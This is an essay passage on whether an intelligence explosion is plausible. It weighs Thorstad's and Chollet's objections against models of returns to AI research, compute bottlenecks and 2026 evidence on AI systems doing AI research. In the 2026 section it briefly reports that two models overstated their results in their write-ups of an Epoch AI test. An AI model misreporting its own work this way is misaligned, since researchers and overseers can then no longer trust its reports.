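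If superintelligence requires a machine to be at least as good as the best humans at everything, present systems clearly don't qualify. They still fail at most of the freelance projects and at some things that almost anyone can do.

Chalmers's working definition, the ability to achieve a very wide range of goals, falls between these two. Professionals completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, while the best AI succeeded on 41.3 per cent. Sceptics can cite this gap, though it compares one system with a different specialist for each job. No individual is a professional architect, animator, game developer and data analyst, so the most intelligent person alive might also fail most of the projects if they had to start work tomorrow. But that person could spend a year learning the trades, and would be much less likely than an AI to hand in visibly unfinished work.

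On this reading no present system clearly qualifies, but the best ones are close enough that whether they qualify depends on how we weigh mathematics against ordinary reliability. None of them is nearly as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, except perhaps at a few narrow tasks such as chess. Chalmers's version of the argument based on specific abilities doesn't require us to decide how to weigh different abilities against each other.

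## Evidence from research on whether intelligence produces more intelligence

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so the proportionality thesis no longer has to rest on examples like Turing. We can compare it with data on how much progress researchers make for their effort. In most fields, progress takes more effort the longer it continues, which at first seems to count against the thesis.

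### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He attacks the further assumption that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four more reasons to doubt it:

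- *Good ideas become harder to find.* Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was below one.
- *One slow step can hold up everything else.* If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the other tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.
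- *Resources and physical laws get in the way.* The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- *Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.* The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

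The chess and Go figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a steady rise in Elo rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The weather forecasting figures don't have this problem, although chaos would limit any forecaster, however intelligent.

Thorstad is more persuasive about Turing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent, yet they designed nothing comparable, so the example seems to be about design skill rather than intelligence. Chalmers could restate his argument in terms of design skill, but the computers Turing designed could not design anything themselves, and the gap in design skill between Turing and an average person does not look small. Without this example, Chalmers has little positive evidence for the proportionality thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

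Thorstad also criticises Bostrom, who wrote the rate of improvement in intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom gave reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low. For example, engineers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation to make it run faster. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long. Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as systems improve, based on a doubling of their intelligence every 18 months. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Thorstad replies that the opposite has happened over the past fifty years, with each improvement in hardware adding less intelligence.

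All these objections are mainly about speed. Thorstad writes that his reasons do not make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. He also requires much faster growth than Chalmers does. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which Thorstad thinks is too slow to count as an explosion. Chalmers allows decades for the step from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence, so twenty years would be fast enough for him.

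### Science as a self-improving system

In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system. Discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and mathematical methods, which help scientists make more discoveries. If this kind of feedback produced explosions, scientific progress should have accelerated explosively by now. Instead, it has been roughly steady, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Chollet didn't think physics had advanced more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years. He attributed the steady pace to harder problems, longer training, and the difficulty of sharing knowledge among so many people.

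The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as progress per unit of research effort, and found that it was falling in nearly every field they examined. Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a trend known as Moore's law. But the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold to keep up that pace, so each researcher was achieving an eighteenth as much.

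The number of physicists depends on birth rates, universities and budgets, so a discovery in physics does not create more of them. But when AI does the research, an improvement that halves the computing power needed to run the AI immediately doubles the number of researchers that the same computers can support. So we also need to know whether the supply of researchers would grow faster than the problems got harder.

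### A model of the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, answer this with a single number, r, the returns to research. It is the number of times capability doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done in a field doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers, and that r stays constant:

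1. To double capability, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1, it has to double. If r is 0.5, it has to quadruple.
2. Each doubling of capability therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. Each doubling of capability also doubles the speed of research, because the researchers are the AI systems that have just improved.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

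If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Time to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 6.6 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 99 years |

When r is 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months, though some physical limit would intervene before then. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is 0.5, capability rises by the same amount each year.

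But at an r of 0.5, capability keeps doubling indefinitely, although each doubling takes longer than the last. In McDermott's series, by contrast, each generation achieved less than the one before, and the total approached a limit. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion, but it doesn't limit how far capability can grow.

A low enough r would still make superintelligence impossible in practice. If r were 0.1, each doubling would take 512 times as long as the last. After a first doubling in one year, the second would take 512 years and the third more than 260,000. But progress could be very fast for a while even with r below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but capability still rises about 30-fold within a year.

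The model gives a very different result for chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. If the total amount of research grew at roughly the same rate as the annual effort, r was about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar values, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They think both may be somewhat too high, because factories also improved through practice and larger scale.

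So research productivity fell 18-fold in a field where r was several times higher than an explosion requires. This greatly weakens the argument from falling productivity. It weakens Chollet's argument too, because an industry with a constant r and an exponentially growing workforce will also show steady progress, measured in doublings. Chip progress could not have exploded on its own, since chips did not design their successors and new factories take years to build. Thorstad's doubts about intelligence itself remain, because doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double its ability to do research.

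### The reply in "Rebooting the singularity"

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered critics such as Thorstad in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). In the philosophical half of the paper, they distinguish strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections, but is still nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with safety.

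Ord gives an example of dramatic progress without accelerating growth. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, even if the underlying growth curve kept the same shape. Thorstad's evidence that growth tends to slow down does little to rule out a one-off change of this kind.

The empirical half of the paper also defends the strong version, with evidence that machine learning has improved fast enough for strong growth to be plausible and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur. The model's default assumption is that doubling effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) doubles the number of AI researchers. Kirk-Giannini defends this assumption by imagining a talented engineer called Ava and a machine that can duplicate her. A company that hires more and more engineers has to accept less able ones,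 whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original.

A critic replied that a company staffed only by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", since all the copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini thinks the copies could retrain and come up with different ideas, as human engineers do. This seems right for small numbers of copies but doubtful for millions. Shared blind spots would reduce how much each extra copy adds, and so lower r, but they don't show that copies are useless.

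### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI did this in 2024. For computer vision, it measured progress by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, and effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report its central estimates for four other areas:

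- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles

Only one of these estimates is below 1, but none is about language models. After allowing for other kinds of improvement, Eth and Davidson guessed that r for AI software as a whole was between about 1 and 4. They lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing.

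Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach a central estimate of 1.2 by adjusting the figure for computer vision five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4 |
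| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that come with larger computers | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The last figure is just above the threshold, and each step in reaching it is a rough judgement. Leaving out only the first adjustment would give 0.6. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 per cent.

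They also account for doubling the number of researchers not doubling the pace of research, partly because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. This changes the factor for each doubling to 2^(p(1/r − 1)), and their middle assumptions make p about 0.3. If r is 0.5, each doubling then takes 23 per cent longer than the last, instead of twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, instead of 29 per cent. The threshold is still at 1, but which side of it r is on matters much less in the short term.

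### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training systems, which takes computing power. Davidson and Houlden imagine that a company replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. They estimate that software progress would be only about eight times as fast, with a range from two to 32, largely because the company would have no additional computers for experiments.

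Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research, based on its share of AI companies' research spending. In the logarithmic growth rates that they use, the combined input grew by

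⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

a year. Software efficiency grew by 1.1, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

That figure applies when labour and computing power grow together. If only AI labour grows, doubling it multiplies the research input by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so the relevant value of r is a third as large, about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of published papers, as Epoch AI had done before, and got values above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Dividing these values by three puts them all below 1 too.

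Ho and Whitfill's criticisms of their own estimates are at least as important as the estimates. Counts of papers in one field omit ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique used in language models that came largely from work on vision. Figures for a single company also leave out what it learns from universities and competitors. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise the estimates, because universities' research inputs have grown more slowly than those of AI companies.

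Some economists think the bottleneck could be much tighter. Their standard formula for combining research labour L and computing power K is

F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose L and K both start at 1, and L then grows without limit. If ρ is −0.2, the L term shrinks to nothing and F approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes this result as an unlimited supply of godlike AIs making software progress only about thirty times as fast.

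The limit is extremely sensitive to ρ. At −0.1 it would be about 1,000, and at zero there would be no limit. A commenter objected that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI has changed by orders of magnitude, and that the formula implies one of them should have become a hard bottleneck, but neither has. The post's author accepted that this was a strong objection to the simple formula, but thought it had less force if researchers need a certain number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because each experiment then needs more computing power as AI advances.

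Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both possibilities in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing power equally, labour and computing power appeared to be good substitutes, which would allow an explosion. When they measured computing power by the number of largest-scale experiments it could support, the two appeared to be complements, so a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion. The result depends on an assumption about how to measure computing power, which nobody has been able to check. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking it by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

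Even the tightest version of the bottleneck limits the pace of research, not what it can eventually achieve. If AI researchers worked at a fixed maximum pace and r were 1, each doubling of capability would take twice as long as the last. These models also assume that computing power is fixed, whereas AI companies keep buying more of it.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

By late 2026, some evidence came from research done by AI systems themselves. On 20 November the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon,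 which METR measures largely on software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

These tasks are a large part of AI researchers' work, so the result is good evidence that AI can contribute to the feedback loop. But it isn't a measure of intelligence. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks being tested. A system could achieve that and still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

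Epoch AI tested originality more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

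Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar weakness in July. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Thorstad's point about slow steps applies here. If people still have to supply the ideas, and that takes a tenth of research time now, research can become at most ten times faster, even if AI makes the engineering instantaneous. But the evidence that AI can't supply ideas comes from only a few tasks, and newer models have supplied ideas in mathematics, including the main ones behind the spanning-tree algorithm.

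OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, records the company's results rather than the steps that led to them. It shows the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

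Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In one from 2020, loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of the computing power used in training, so each further 10 per cent cut in loss takes about eight times as much computing power. Larger training runs alone therefore can't easily explain the acceleration, which is what we would expect if AI had begun to speed up its own development. But the record doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI may have had more researchers, more computing power for experiments, or one unusually good idea. To estimate r, we would need to know how much the research input had grown, but the loss figures cover only the output.

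Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (published 4 December) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so larger training runs were evidently not essential to progress. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the economists who expect it to limit the search for better algorithms.

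Faster algorithmic progress would also raise the estimates of r. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Using this figure instead of the threefold in Ho and Whitfill's calculation raises r from 0.96 to about 1.6. With computing power fixed, r is still only about 0.5.

No estimate so far is precise enough to show whether AI research is above or below the threshold. Even a precise estimate would not settle the question, because r can change. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

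### How far software could improve

If r falls to zero, progress stops, so whether superintelligence is possible depends partly on the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI can do all AI research, developers could still make AI training between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient. They say the estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

Part of the estimate comes from the human brain, which performs roughly 10²⁴ operations as a person grows from a baby into an expert. Davidson and Houlden assume that training an AI to replace AI researchers would take 10²⁸, or ten thousand times as many. Because the brain learns with far fewer operations, we know that doing so is physically possible. Kaplan's figure suggests a smaller gap. If 10²⁶ operations were enough to train such a model, it would need only a hundred times as many as a person.

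The rest of the estimate is about how far software could surpass the brain, and the evidence for this is thinner. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, if we count one a second. By the rules developers use for language models, that is far too little data for a network of its size. People also spend most of their lives learning things unrelated to their profession. Davidson and Houlden infer that a learner with better data could do much more with the same number of operations, though the rules for language models may not apply to brains.

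These gains would not necessarily add up to superintelligence. In these models, software "doubles" when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when another improvement speeds up research by the same amount. Ord therefore calls the process a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He considers the models a lower limit on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world.

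Davidson and Houlden use a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to convert gains in efficiency into gains in intelligence. If there were 30,000 AI systems as good as the best human researchers, a millionfold gain in efficiency might produce 30 million that think four times as fast. Each would be ahead of the best human researcher by about three times the gap between that person and a typical expert at a leading AI company. If the same conversion held for a 10¹⁶-fold gain, the lead would be about seven such gaps. Such systems would clearly be greater-than-human AI, at least in AI research. Nobody has measured the difference between a human and a mouse in the same units, but it seems much larger.

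None of this depends on an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective computing power has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, the progress in their range would take between six and 16 years. At a tenth of that pace, it would take between 60 and 160 years.
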